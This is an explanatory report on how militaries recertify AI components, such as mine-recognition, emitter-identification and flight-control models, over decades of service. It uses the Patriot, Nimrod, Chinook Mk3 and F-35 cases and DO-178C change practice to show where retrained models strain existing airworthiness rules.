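# Recertifying AI components in weapons platforms over multi-decade service lives

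## What has to be recertified, and why is a long service life a problem?

Recertification renews an authority's formal finding that a system meets its requirements, after the system has changed or time has passed. Armed forces routinely recertify aircraft, ships, vehicles and missiles, many of which stay in service for decades and are upgraded many times. In the 2020s some of these platforms began to carry learned components, whose behaviour comes from a model trained on data rather than from rules that programmers wrote. Learned components now recognise mines, and in trials they have identified radar signals and steered fighter aircraft.

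AI components fit awkwardly into a certification practice developed for equipment that seldom changes. A learned component may need a new version within weeks, and its processor may go out of production within ten years. Leaving the component unchanged is also risky, because the vehicles, weather and countermeasures it faces keep changing. A military that approves one therefore has to work out how far the approval still holds five, fifteen or thirty years later.

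### Learned components on weapons platforms

Developers of a learned component collect examples of, say, trucks instead of writing a rule that spells out what a truck looks like. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the common method, supervised learning. Developers gather pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, where each x is an input, such as an image, and each y is its correct label. They assume that some unknown function f links inputs to labels, and look for a function h that approximates f. They adjust the model's weights, the numbers inside it, until a measure of error on the examples is small.

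Developers want a function that also works on images outside the training set. They cannot test it on every possible image, because a single frame of high-definition video holds over six million values. Instead, they have to measure its performance on a sample of test images, and the result is informative only about images that resemble the sample.

The US Navy's underwater drones carry learned models that detect mines in sonar and camera data. Stone (2026) reported in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* that the Navy awarded Domino Data Lab a contract worth up to $99.7 million in April 2026. Domino's software lets the Navy train these models, monitor their performance in the field and send out corrections.

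In a Lockheed Martin (2026) flight test, a model on an F-35 fighter identified emitters, which are sources of radio signals such as radars (Breaking Defense, 2026), and showed its identifications on the pilot's display. The model was small enough to run on the jet's onboard computers. After the flight, engineers labelled emitters of a new class, retrained the model within minutes and loaded the new version for the next flight. The company's announcement gives no error rates for either version.

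Some learned components fly the aircraft. In May and June 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab let Centaur, an AI agent from Helsing, control a Gripen E fighter on three test flights, according to the company statement in EDR Magazine's *Saab achieves AI milestone with Gripen E* (2025). Centaur carried out manoeuvres for combat beyond visual range. Breaking Defense reported that on the third flight it faced a real Gripen D, and that the test team varied the starting distances and speeds and at times disabled command-and-control data.

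A frozen model is one whose weights do not change after approval. Early certification work in civil aviation concentrates on frozen models, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. On suitable hardware, a frozen model can always give the same output for the same input, which makes its test results repeatable.

### What a certificate covers

Certification of conventional aviation software relies on tracing. Engineers document what the software must do, connect every function to one of those requirements, and test that the software meets each requirement, as Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes. They also test what happens when equipment fails or a sensor delivers bad data. A learned component can't be fully traced this way, because no passage of code corresponds to a requirement such as "tell a truck from a bus". Assessors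 have to examine the training data and validation methods as well as the software.

The resulting approval applies to one configuration. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFPD62-6* (2025), a US policy directive, defines airworthiness as "the property of an air system configuration" to fly safely within approved limits of use. The definition comes from the Department of Defense's *DoD Airworthiness Policy* (2024). A change to the system's hardware, software or use therefore raises the question of whether it is still airworthy.

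*AWB-100A*, a bulletin from the USAF Center of Excellence for Airworthiness, sets out what this means in practice for American programme offices. A programme manager certifies individual aircraft that match the identified configuration and are in a condition for safe flight. The programme office must then maintain airworthiness for as long as the system is in use. An approval also affirms that the appropriate authority has accepted any remaining risk.

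Airworthiness covers only safe flight. An aircraft can fly safely while its classifier misidentifies buses as missile launchers, so a component that helps aim weapons must also satisfy rules on weapons and operational testing. Each of these approvals requires someone to justify trusting the component.

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in stated conditions. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) ties a safety case to "a given application in a given environment".

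An invented fleet makes the parts of such a case easier to see. Suppose that an air force operates 200 aircraft from 2030 to 2060 and flies each of them 300 hours a year. Every aircraft carries a camera and a model that classifies the vehicles in view, and the air force updates the model every quarter. No such fleet exists, and the numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy. The assurance case for the first version of the model might contain the following:

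- Claim: in the approved operating conditions, the classifier mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones rarely enough that crews can use its labels as one source among several.
- Argument: the tests covered those conditions, the error rate in the tests stayed below the agreed limit, and crews check each label against another source before they act on it.
- Evidence: the test results, records of where the test images came from, and trials with crews.
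- Assumptions: the camera and processor match those in the tests, the aircraft fly at the tested heights, and the vehicles on the ground look like the vehicles in the test images.

Much of what can go wrong over thirty years comes from assumptions that no longer hold. The test results remain an accurate record of the tests, but they gradually stop describing the current aircraft or the ground it flies over. Paterson and colleagues stress that the arguments in a safety case hold only when the stated context holds. The UK government's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on safety cases for military air systems, includes a checklist for the operating context and guidance on maintaining the case throughout the aircraft's life. Engineers often draw the case as a diagram, which makes it easier to find the claims that depend on a given assumption.

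The assumptions behind a certification can fail even if the equipment doesn't change. Thomas Robinson, Domino's chief operating officer, gave Stone the example of drones whose models were trained on Russian mines in the Baltic Sea, but which the Navy then needs to find Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz. The drone, its sonar and the model's weights would all match the approved configuration, but the operating conditions would be different.

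### Service lives, processors and updates

The B-52 bomber is an extreme case of a long service life. The first aircraft entered service in 1955 with a projected life of 20 years, according to *B-52 Bomber* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office. The Air Force received the last one in 1962 and intends to fly the remaining 76 through the 2050s, when the youngest will be about ninety years old.

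Thirteen programmes to modernise the B-52 are in progress, at an estimated total cost of $21 billion. They include new engines, a new radar and new communications equipment. Such programmes would keep changing the systems around a learned component on the aircraft. For example, if its developers had trained it on data from the old radar, the new radar could supply inputs unlike anything in the training set.

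GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) puts the end of the F-35 programme at 2088, and a 2025 GAO report put the whole life cycle at 77 years. The US services have over 800 of the aircraft and plan to buy about 1,700 more by the mid-2040s. No single jet has to last as long as the programme, but one bought in 2045 could still have four decades ahead of it. Programme officials also told GAO that several configurations are in service at once, each with its own maintenance practices and parts. A new AI model might therefore need evidence for several different aircraft.

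Processors do not stay in production nearly as long. Nvidia's Jetson modules, small commercial computers for running models inside machines, are an example with public dates, though a weapons programme may well use something else. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia accelerates end of life for some Jetson AI processors* reported in 2026 that the remaining modules of two generations, introduced in 2017 and 2018, will ship for the last time in July 2027 because of a shortage of the older memory chips they use. The dates come from a reseller, Connect Tech, which says it based them on Nvidia's timelines.

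Published end dates are a weak basis for planning because they can change in either direction. Nvidia's *Jetson Product Lifecycle* showed the AGX Xavier Industrial module as available through July 2031, but Wccftech's *NVIDIA Discontinues Older Jetson Modules With LPDDR4 Memory* later listed it among the discontinued modules. The discontinuation removed four years of expected supply. By contrast, Nvidia's *Product Lifecycle Extension of Jetson Xavier NX and Jetson Orin family* extended the availability of its commercial Orin modules from early 2030 to early 2032.

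Connect Tech's *Jetson Product Lifecycle* lists January 2036 as the end of production for the T4000, one of the newer modules. If the invented fleet entered service with the T4000 in 2030, production would end about 24 years before the aircraft retired. That would limit how long the air force could repair the approved configuration with new parts. It would not by itself force a change, because the modules could keep working long after production ended and the air force could buy a stock in advance.

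Models change fastest. The Navy used to need up to six months to update a mine-recognition model for new kinds of mine, and Domino says it has cut this to days. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports a similar reduction, 97 per cent, from a Navy exercise in the autumn of 2023. Both figures come from organisations with a stake in the work. They also cover only the time needed to update a model, not the time needed to show that the updated model deserves as much trust as the old one.

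American policy favours short update cycles. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, ordered its AI office to get the latest frontier models to users within 30 days of public release, saying that it "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". The order covers commercial general-purpose models and sets no deadline for a classifier in an aircraft. However, the same memorandum also requires "blockers" in testing and certification to be removed, creates a monthly board that can waive requirements not fixed by statute, and calls for designs that let programmes replace components "at commercial velocity". Fast updates can matter, since a drone with an outdated model may miss mines.

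| What | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| B-52, first entry into service to planned end (GAO) | 1955 to the 2050s | about 100 years |
| F-35 programme (GAO) | to 2088 | 77 years |
| Invented fleet | 2030 to 2060 | 30 years |
| Older Jetson generations, introduction to last shipment (Tom's Hardware) | 2017 or 2018 to 2027 | 9 to 10 years |
| Update of a Navy mine-recognition model, old process (Stone) | | up to 6 months |
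| The same update with Domino's software, by the company's account (Stone) | | days |
| Retraining of the F-35 emitter model in the test (Lockheed Martin) | | minutes |

The hypothetical fleet flies 60,000 hours a year, or 1.8 million hours over its 30-year service life. With quarterly updates, it goes through 120 versions of the model, and each version is used for 15,000 flight hours before the next one replaces it. If each processor stays in production for about ten years, the fleet outlasts three of them. If a full recertification takes six months, developers will have finished two newer versions by the time the authority approves one.

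### Four kinds of change

Four things can happen to a learned component over such a period, often in combination.

- The air force can leave the model frozen. The weights then stay the same while vehicles, camouflage and weather drift away from the test images, so that the old error rate no longer applies.
- Engineers can patch the code around the model. If a patch changes how the software corrects light levels or resizes each frame, different numbers reach the model, and its labels can change although nobody touched the weights.
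- Developers can retrain the model. The new weights may produce errors on cases that the old ones got right, known as negative flips, even when average accuracy improves.
- The air force can move the model to new hardware. Small differences in rounding or timing can then alter outputs that testers recorded on the old processor.

Some changes invalidate only part of the evidence. A patch to a maintenance menu probably leaves the classifier's test results valid, whereas a new camera may invalidate most of them. Engineers use change impact analysis to trace what a modification can affect and decide which evidence to renew. Retraining is hard to analyze this way because it can alter all of the weights at once, and an engineer cannot tell from the new weights which kinds of vehicle the change will affect.

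No learned component has yet served for decades in a weapon. In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced an F-35 flight that it described as the first in which a tactical AI model put an independent identification on the pilot's display. Centaur first flew the Gripen in May 2025, and the Navy demonstrated fast retraining in 2023. Evidence about long service lives therefore has to come from elsewhere. Some approvals for conventional military software have remained in force after the facts they relied on changed, but that software was never retrained on new data. Learned components now in use are retrained, though few have been in use long enough to lose their processor or supplier.

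## What have older weapons shown about approvals that outlived the facts?

Official investigators have documented four programmes in which the case for trusting a weapon or aircraft failed. The US Army used Patriot missiles and the Royal Air Force flew Nimrod patrol aircraft on assumptions that were no longer true. Britain bought Chinook Mk3 helicopters but could not approve them because it lacked evidence about their software. The Pentagon accepted new F-35 fighters before an upgrade to their computers was ready. None of the four programmes involved a learned component. Investigators chose these cases because they went wrong, so they show how approvals fail but not how often.

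### Patriot at Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery protecting the Dhahran air base never engaged the missile. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), GAO traced the failure to a timing error that grew the longer the battery's computer ran.

Engineers originally designed Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying over Europe at up to about Mach 2. They expected each battery to move often, so the enemy could not find it, and to run for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf, the Army generally kept its batteries in fixed positions, and it used them against Scuds, which fly at about Mach 5 and which no Patriot had faced before.

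Once the radar had detected something that moved like a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict the small region of sky, called the range gate, where it would appear next. The radar then processed only the signals from inside that region, and the system treated an object that appeared there as a confirmed Scud.

The prediction needed the time in seconds, but the computer's clock counted tenths of a second, so the software multiplied the count by 0.1. In binary, the digits of 0.1 never end (0.000110011001100…), much as those of one third never end in decimal. The computer stored numbers in 24 bits and cut off the remaining digits. In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), the computer scientist Robert Skeel calculated that the stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), or roughly 0.0999999046. Each tick of the clock therefore lost about 0.000000095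 seconds.

After 100 hours the clock had counted 3,600,000 ticks:

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

A Scud covers a long distance in a third of a second. GAO calculated how far the range gate would move away from the missile:

| Hours of continuous running | Timing error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
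| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a missile travelling at about 2,000 metres per second, which is faster than Mach 5. At Mach 5, the shift after 100 hours would be closer to 575 metres. The difference hardly matters, because Patriot lost its target once the gate had shifted by half its width. GAO estimated that this happened after about 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

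Skeel noticed that this explanation was incomplete. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not on how long the computer has been running. If the software had converted both times with the same faulty value, nearly all the error would have cancelled out. For two pulses a second apart, the remaining error would have been about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud moves about two millimetres.

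According to Skeel, the errors stopped cancelling because of an earlier improvement to the software. When programmers adapted it for fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate routine for converting the time, but they did not insert it in all of the half-dozen or so places that needed it. The computer then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the whole error accumulated since start-up went into the prediction. Skeel does not name his source for this, but his account explains why so small an error mattered, which GAO's explanation leaves open.

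The Army had two weeks' warning. On 11 February its Patriot project office received Israeli data that showed a 20 per cent shift after eight hours. Officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual because they assumed that other users did not run their batteries for so long. They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February, but they never used the data to calculate when the system would stop tracking. The calculation was simple because the error grew steadily. A shift of 20 per cent in eight hours is 2.5 per cent an hour, which reaches 50 per cent at hour 20.

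On 21 February the project office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not specify how long. The battery at Dhahran must have started its final run at about that time. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the error to zero, so telling crews to restart every few hours would probably have kept the gate on target.

The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Army officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging wartime transport. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), which drew on Army documents, dated the tape's arrival in Saudi Arabia to 24 February, and both dates can be right if the tape then took two days to reach Dhahran. Nobody can be sure that the fix would have saved the soldiers because, as Skeel noted, there were serious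 doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds even when they tracked them properly.

The Army's own units could not have supplied the Israeli data, because Patriot had no built-in recorder and American commanders decided against external ones, fearing they might shut the system down. A classifier on an aircraft could have the same problem. Unless someone records its camera images and the labels it assigns, nobody will notice when its error rate starts to climb.

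An improvement to a system with an AI component can also be left half-finished. A patch that corrects the brightness of a camera's images makes them more accurate, but a model trained on the earlier, darker images may do worse with the corrected ones.

### Nimrod XV230, 2006

The faulty assumption at Dhahran was a few months old, but the one in the Nimrod case had built up over decades. On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, then a senior barrister, to investigate the wider causes, and published the result as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

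The aircraft had entered service in 1969. In the review's executive summary (*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*), Haddon-Cave identified design flaws from three dates. The manufacturer fitted a hot-air duct in about 1969. Its successor company added a cooling unit, with more hot ducting, in about 1979, and permanent equipment for refuelling in flight in about 1989. After the 1989 change, fuel could overflow during refuelling and collect in a compartment that held a duct hot enough to ignite it. Haddon-Cave thought this was the most likely cause of the fire, and a leak from a fuel coupling the next most likely.

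New regulations in 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team drew up the Nimrod's between 2001 and 2005, more than thirty years after the aircraft entered service. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to passages of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave called the safety case the best opportunity to find the flaws and concluded that a competent one would have prevented the accident.

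BAE Systems handed over its part with 40 per cent of the hazards still marked "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot duct, was among them. The ministry's team then graded it "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the company hired as independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. George Baber, the officer who had led the ministry's team, later told the inquest that fuel couplings beside a hot-air pipe were a "fundamental design flaw", as Army Technology reported.

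Three organisations missed the hazard. Haddon-Cave's explanation was that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork.

The Nimrod's thirty years of safe flying were evidence of its safety, but much of that flying took place before the aircraft and its use changed. The permanent refuelling equipment was only about 17 years old when XV230 was lost. The RAF had also begun to use its Nimrods much more heavily in the late 1990s, over Kosovo and later Afghanistan and Iraq, while the airframes aged and the ministry kept postponing their retirement. Only a small part of the safety record came from flights like XV230's last one. There had also been warnings, such as the rupture of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004.

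Some of the pressure came from elsewhere in the ministry. Haddon-Cave described how years of reorganisation and a drive to cut military logistics costs by 20 per cent drew attention away from airworthiness. The replacement aircraft was also late. If it had arrived on time, XV230 would probably have retired before 2006.

Haddon-Cave (2009) noted in *Nimrod Review*, a statement issued that December, that the ministry had accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations and set up an independent airworthiness authority. In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave, by then a High Court judge, said that safety cases for old aircraft tended to describe the machine as designed and ignore its age. Once finished, they sat on shelves, and very few people at the Nimrod's home base knew that the aircraft had a safety case.

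In the same speech, Haddon-Cave endorsed a warning from John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York. They thought it counterproductive to reconstruct, decades later, the safety case that engineers should have written during development. They thought it better to start with the hazards crews face now and check whether anything controls them. An air force that inherits an old classifier with little documentation could follow that advice by spending less effort on reconstructing how the developers tested the model in 2030 and more on finding out which vehicles it misidentifies today.

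People who have to reapprove a learned component will also be tempted to rely on a long record without accidents. In the invented fleet, the classifier might complete 15 years and 900,000 flight hours without a serious incident, but the current quarterly version would account for at most 15,000 of those hours. If most of the flying had been over one region, the record would be weak evidence of how the classifier performs over another.

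### Chinook Mk3, 2001 to 2009

Whereas the Nimrod had an approval it did not deserve, Britain's Chinook Mk3 helicopters may have been sound, but nobody could show it. The Ministry of Defence ordered eight from Boeing in 1995 for special forces, with an advanced cockpit, and planned to have them in service by November 1998. Boeing delivered them in 2001 and fulfilled its contract, but they went into storage because their avionics software did not meet British military airworthiness standards, according to *Ministry of Defence*, the National Audit Office's 2008 report on the helicopters.

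The contract did not give the ministry access to the source code, the program text as programmers wrote it, because the ministry had not asked for it. British assessors therefore could not judge the software's safety risks or establish whether the helicopters met the standard. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee called this omission "irresponsible", in a passage reprinted with the government's reply in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes on the Fourth to the Sixth* (2009). Military buyers now try to secure such rights in advance, with mixed results.

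In the meantime the ministry allowed only limited trial flights. Special forces need to fly low and at night, but Public Finance's *MoD bought helicopters that can barely fly* (2004) reported that the £259 million fleet could fly only in clear weather and above 500 feet.

The ministry spent years choosing a remedy. It analysed twelve options and in June 2004 settled on a project called Fix to Field, which would have made the advanced helicopters airworthy. Negotiations over the price dragged on. By 2007 Britain was sending more troops to Afghanistan and needed helicopters there, so the ministry dropped the project and decided to convert all eight to the standard of its older Chinooks. It did not consult Boeing before deciding, and the estimated cost of the conversion later rose by 70 per cent. The National Audit Office put the total bill at about £422 million, or more than £50 million per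 helicopter.

Conversion worked because the older Chinooks were already flying with an approved cockpit. The ministry gave up the new capability and returned to a configuration for which it had evidence. An air force could similarly reinstall the previous version of a learned component. That would help only if the previous version still suited the conditions, and an air force often updates a model because the old one no longer does.

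Withholding approval also created risks. Special forces still had to fly at night, so the ministry fitted some of its older Chinooks with thermal imagers, night-vision goggles and moving maps. This package made the aircraft harder to fly, and assessors judged it a key risk to airworthiness, according to the committee's chairman, Edward Leigh, in the UK Parliament's *Report on MoD's Chinook helicopter programme* (2009). The committee also concluded that the shortage of helicopters had forced British troops to make more dangerous journeys by road. The ministry accepted this only in part, replying that its commanders had had enough helicopters and flying hours until mid-2006.

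So the strict decision on the Mk3 moved some of the risk to other aircraft and to soldiers on the ground. The same can happen with a classifier. If an authority bars a model from use for lack of evidence, crews will identify vehicles by eye or with an older tool. The authority needs to know how often those methods fail before it calls its decision safe.

### The F-35's Technology Refresh 3 and Block 4

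The F-35 programme took the opposite course and accepted aircraft before their new software was finished. Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3) upgrades the jet's computer hardware and the software that runs on it. It provides the processing power for Block 4, a much larger package that originally included 66 new capabilities.

The TR-3 upgrade was due in April 2023. That July, the Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35s because problems with the upgrade would have kept them from being fully combat-capable. Lockheed Martin kept building the jets, and deliveries resumed a year later with an interim version of the software. GAO found that the Pentagon resumed deliveries partly to avoid leaving more than 100 jets, worth about $9 billion, parked at the factory, according to Forecast International's *A Sobering Report on the DoD's Largest Weapons Program* (2025).

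NGAUS's *F-35 Fighter Program Faces Further Delays* reports, citing GAO, that all 110 aircraft Lockheed delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days. GAO noted that the Pentagon kept paying the contractors bonuses meant to encourage on-time delivery. As of September 2025, Lockheed planned to deliver combat-ready jets with TR-3 in 2026, three years behind schedule.

Block 4 has slipped further. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) put it at least five years behind the original estimate and more than $6 billion above it. That overrun is based on the programme's latest full estimate, $16.5 billion, which dates from 2021, according to Defense One (2025). The Pentagon now plans to finish a reduced version in 2031. It has put off some capabilities until about 2033 because they need a better engine. It dropped others before they could be installed because they "no longer meet warfighter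 needs", as Defence Industry Europe's *Government Accountability Office warns Lockheed Martin's F-35 Block 4 upgrades face delays* quoted from GAO.

Later GAO figures, for fiscal 2025, give some idea of the effect on the fleet. A jet is fully mission capable if it can carry out all its assigned missions. The share of Air Force F-35As that met this standard fell from 54 per cent in 2021 to 36.2 per cent in 2024 and 28.5 per cent in 2025, according to Defence Industry Europe's *GAO report says F-35 readiness declined in fiscal 2025 amid software issues*. Across all American F-35s, the share fell from 38 per cent in 2021 to 25 per cent in 2025, according to TechRadar's *800 F-35 airplane fleet struggles to justify its $1.6 trillion price tag*.

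Air Force officials attributed part of the latest fall to new jets whose software did not yet allow them to perform every mission. They also cited corrosion, and the decline began before the first TR-3 jets arrived, so the figures do not show how much of it the upgrade caused.

Unlike the Army at Dhahran, the Pentagon knew the jets fell short when it accepted them, and it expected to fix the shortfall later. That can be reasonable, since pilots can train on an aircraft that is not ready for war. But it depends on people keeping track of what each jet can do, for as long as the fleet is mixed.

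The programme also made one upgrade depend on another. Developers could not fully prove the Block 4 functions on the aircraft until the TR-3 computer worked, so its delay held up everything planned for it. Learned components will often be in this position, because better models tend to need faster processors. Suppose the hypothetical air force orders a new processor for 2040 and a larger model to run on it. If the processor arrives three years late, developers will have produced twelve quarterly versions of the larger model without testing any of them on the real hardware. Meanwhile, the old model will still be flying, and its developers may well have moved to the new one.

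### What changes when the component is learned

The four cases involved ordinary engineering, and investigators could explain them with ordinary methods. GAO's staff read the Patriot's program, down to selected machine instructions, found the calculation that went wrong, and checked the Army's correction by doing their own calculations. Nobody can do this with a trained classifier, because if it starts to confuse buses with missile launchers, there is no faulty line of code to find and correct.

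The Patriot's error was also unusually easy to predict. It grew in proportion to time, so one measurement at eight hours was enough to calculate the 20-hour limit. A classifier's errors need not grow smoothly. A classifier might label trucks correctly for years and then fail on a new model of truck when one first appears. Engineers therefore have to set its operating limit from tests across many conditions, since they can't extrapolate from a single result with much confidence.

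Access to source code would have greatly helped the assessors of the Chinook Mk3. It would help less with a learned component, because assessors would also need the training and test data.

Some of the Nimrod's problems cannot occur in a model, because weights do not corrode or leak. That could make complacency worse, because an inspector who finds a frozen model unchanged may conclude that the approval is still valid, even though the camera that feeds it has aged.

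Learned components can be retested much faster than older systems such as the Nimrod's fuel system. A test team can run a new version of a classifier on thousands of stored images overnight and compare its labels with those of the old version. The team can repeat this for every update, provided that the air force has kept the images and adds recent ones from its own flights. If it stopped adding images in 2030, later versions could pass without being tested on any vehicle introduced after that year.

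## How does airworthiness practice handle changed software, and where do learned components not fit?

Airworthiness authorities routinely approve changes to flight software. They rarely have to re-examine the whole program, because engineers can usually show which parts a change affects. Developers who retrain a model cannot show this in the same way, and regulators have so far written much more about approving a first model than about approving later versions.

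Most of the practice rests on DO-178C, a standard for civil flight software that the American body RTCA published in 2011. Civil regulators do not govern military aircraft, but military authorities borrow the civil standards. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* (de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, Airbus) explains that the armed services in the United States certify their own aircraft and that European Union law leaves military aircraft to national authorities. In Britain, the Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems* (2024) lists DO-178C among the frameworks that still apply to AI.

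### Changing conventional flight software

Suppose that an aircraft warns its pilot when it descends below 300 metres with the wheels up, and that the air force wants the warning to sound at 400 metres. A programmer could make the change in a minute. How much work follows depends on the software's level, which engineers assign according to the worst effect that a failure could have on the aircraft. DO-178C sets the following demands:

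| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Code that the tests must run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every statement and every outcome of every decision, with proof that each condition can change the decision on its own |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every statement and every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount |
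| E | None | 0 | None |

Engineers begin by classifying the change. Under European civil rules, a minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or anything else that bears on airworthiness, and every other change is major. The Military Aviation Authority uses the same two classes for changes to an aircraft type's approved design. It certifies major changes itself and leaves most minor ones to the project team or an approved company. The US Air Force separates modifications that a programme office must report to the service's airworthiness authority from those the office can handle itself.

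Under European guidance, a change to the code of Level A or B software normally counts as major, unless engineers only vary a parameter within a range they have already verified. If the original tests covered warning heights from 200 to 500 metres, changing the height to 400 metres could be minor.

The engineers then do a change impact analysis. They list the requirement, the code and the tests that mention the warning height, and look for other functions that read the same number. They also check whether the new code needs more memory or takes longer to run. Such an analysis should have caught the half-finished improvement to the Patriot's timing software.

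Tracing makes the analysis possible. At the higher levels it extends to individual lines of source code, so an engineer can follow the links from the requirement "warn at 300 metres" to a few lines of code and a few tests.

After changing the code, the team writes tests for the new height and reruns the old tests for every function the analysis flagged, which is called regression testing. If an unflagged function later turns out to behave differently, the analysis missed a connection and the team has to repeat the analysis.

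Finally, the developer submits a summary of the work and an index of the exact versions involved, and the authority makes a new finding for the new configuration. In the US Air Force, engineers identify which criteria the change affects in MIL-HDBK-516C, a Pentagon handbook of airworthiness criteria with a chapter on computer systems and software. They show compliance with those criteria again and get the appropriate authority to accept any remaining risk. The rest of the earlier evidence carries over.

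DO-178C also has provisions for previously developed software that developers modify, install on a different aircraft, use for a new purpose, build with new tools, or raise to a higher software level. Developers can reuse existing evidence that the change does not affect. If they move the software to a new processor, they have to repeat the hardware/software integration tests and can't rely on results specific to the old processor.

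### Where retraining breaks the chain

If developers retrained the invented fleet's classifier to recognise a new type of truck, the first step, classifying the change, would be difficult. Although weights are parameters, the exception for verified ranges does not fit them, because the testers verified only one set of values for what may be millions of weights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) noted in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning that its rule on major and minor changes might need new guidance for AI. It also expected to need guidance on which AI-related data belong to the approved design.

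Impact analysis runs into the way training works. In the most common method, a computer repeatedly adjusts each weight w by a small step:

w(new) = w(old) − η × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the error over the training examples, ∂L/∂w measures how much that error would change if w changed slightly, and η sets the size of the step. Adding pictures of the new truck changes L, which changes the adjustment to almost every weight. The same weights also help produce the labels for buses, tanks and ambulances. An engineer therefore cannot isolate the change to a few weights, as they could isolate a change in the warning height to the few lines of code that mention it.

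Developers can limit how many weights change. EASA describes transfer learning, in which developers start from a trained model, typically keep its early layers fixed because these detect general features such as edges and colours, and retrain the later ones. A picture of a bus still passes through the retrained layers, so its label can change even if developers didn't add or remove any bus pictures in the training data.

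Nor can engineers trace a requirement to particular weights. They can, however, trace it to data.

De Cacqueray and colleagues show how to turn a system requirement into a dataset requirement, using a hypothetical camera system that helps a tanker aircraft find the aircraft it is refuelling. One requirement is that the system must work in clear and cloudy skies. They refine this into four lighting conditions, sunny and cloudy mornings and afternoons, and require each to make up 25 per cent of the images in the main datasets. An assessor can check this by counting the images.

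The links from requirements to data are useful, but they do not show how the model behaves. An assessor can confirm that a quarter of the images show cloudy mornings without learning whether the model works on cloudy mornings. A changed requirement also affects more of the system when it is linked to data than when it is linked to code. The hypothetical system recognises F-15s and F-16s, and its designers specified that 30 per cent of images show only F-15s, 30 per cent only F-16s, 30 per cent both and 10 per cent neither. If the air force adds a third type of aircraft, these shares no longer fit. The developers must redesign the datasets and retrain the model, after which its performance on the F-15 and F-16 is uncertain again.

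Code coverage is almost meaningless for neural networks. The program that runs a network mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so a single image can exercise nearly every statement in it. A test team could meet the Level C coverage requirement in the table above with one photograph of a truck, without learning anything about how the classifier handles buses.

EASA instead proposes that developers cover the operating conditions by evaluating performance across all pairs of the parameters that describe them. The other Airbus example, a target-recognition system for drones, has to work at three times of day, in five kinds of environment and in four seasons. There are 60 combinations, but a well-chosen set of 20 contains every pair of values. If the model failed only in cities at dusk in winter, that combination might be among the 40 left untested. Pairwise coverage is still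 far more informative than counting statements, and a team with enough images could test all 60 combinations.

The authority also makes a different kind of finding for a learned component. If the wheels-up warning fails to sound at 390 metres, the software is wrong and somebody has to correct it or justify leaving it. But a classifier that mislabels one truck in fifty may be within its agreed limit. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for the US civil regulator from the committee writing an industry standard for machine learning in aviation, describes safety as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Two versions can meet the same threshold while making different mistakes, so a pass for the new version does not show that it behaves like the old one.

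Some of the older practice carries over well to learned components. Engineers can confirm that every aircraft has the right weights by comparing files, as they would for other software. EASA also wants developers to keep a frozen model's training, validation and test data, and the tools that processed the data, under configuration control. An air force that did this in 2030 would at least know in 2045 what it had approved.

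### What the regulators have offered so far

In February 2024 Britain's Military Aviation Authority issued a notice saying that suitable standards for AI did not exist. It told developers to keep using its existing principles and promised specific standards "in due course". Twenty months later it replaced that promise with more practical advice in a second notice, *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025). The regulator still could not prescribe a solution to the problems of verifying AI, except designing the surrounding system to limit what the model can do.

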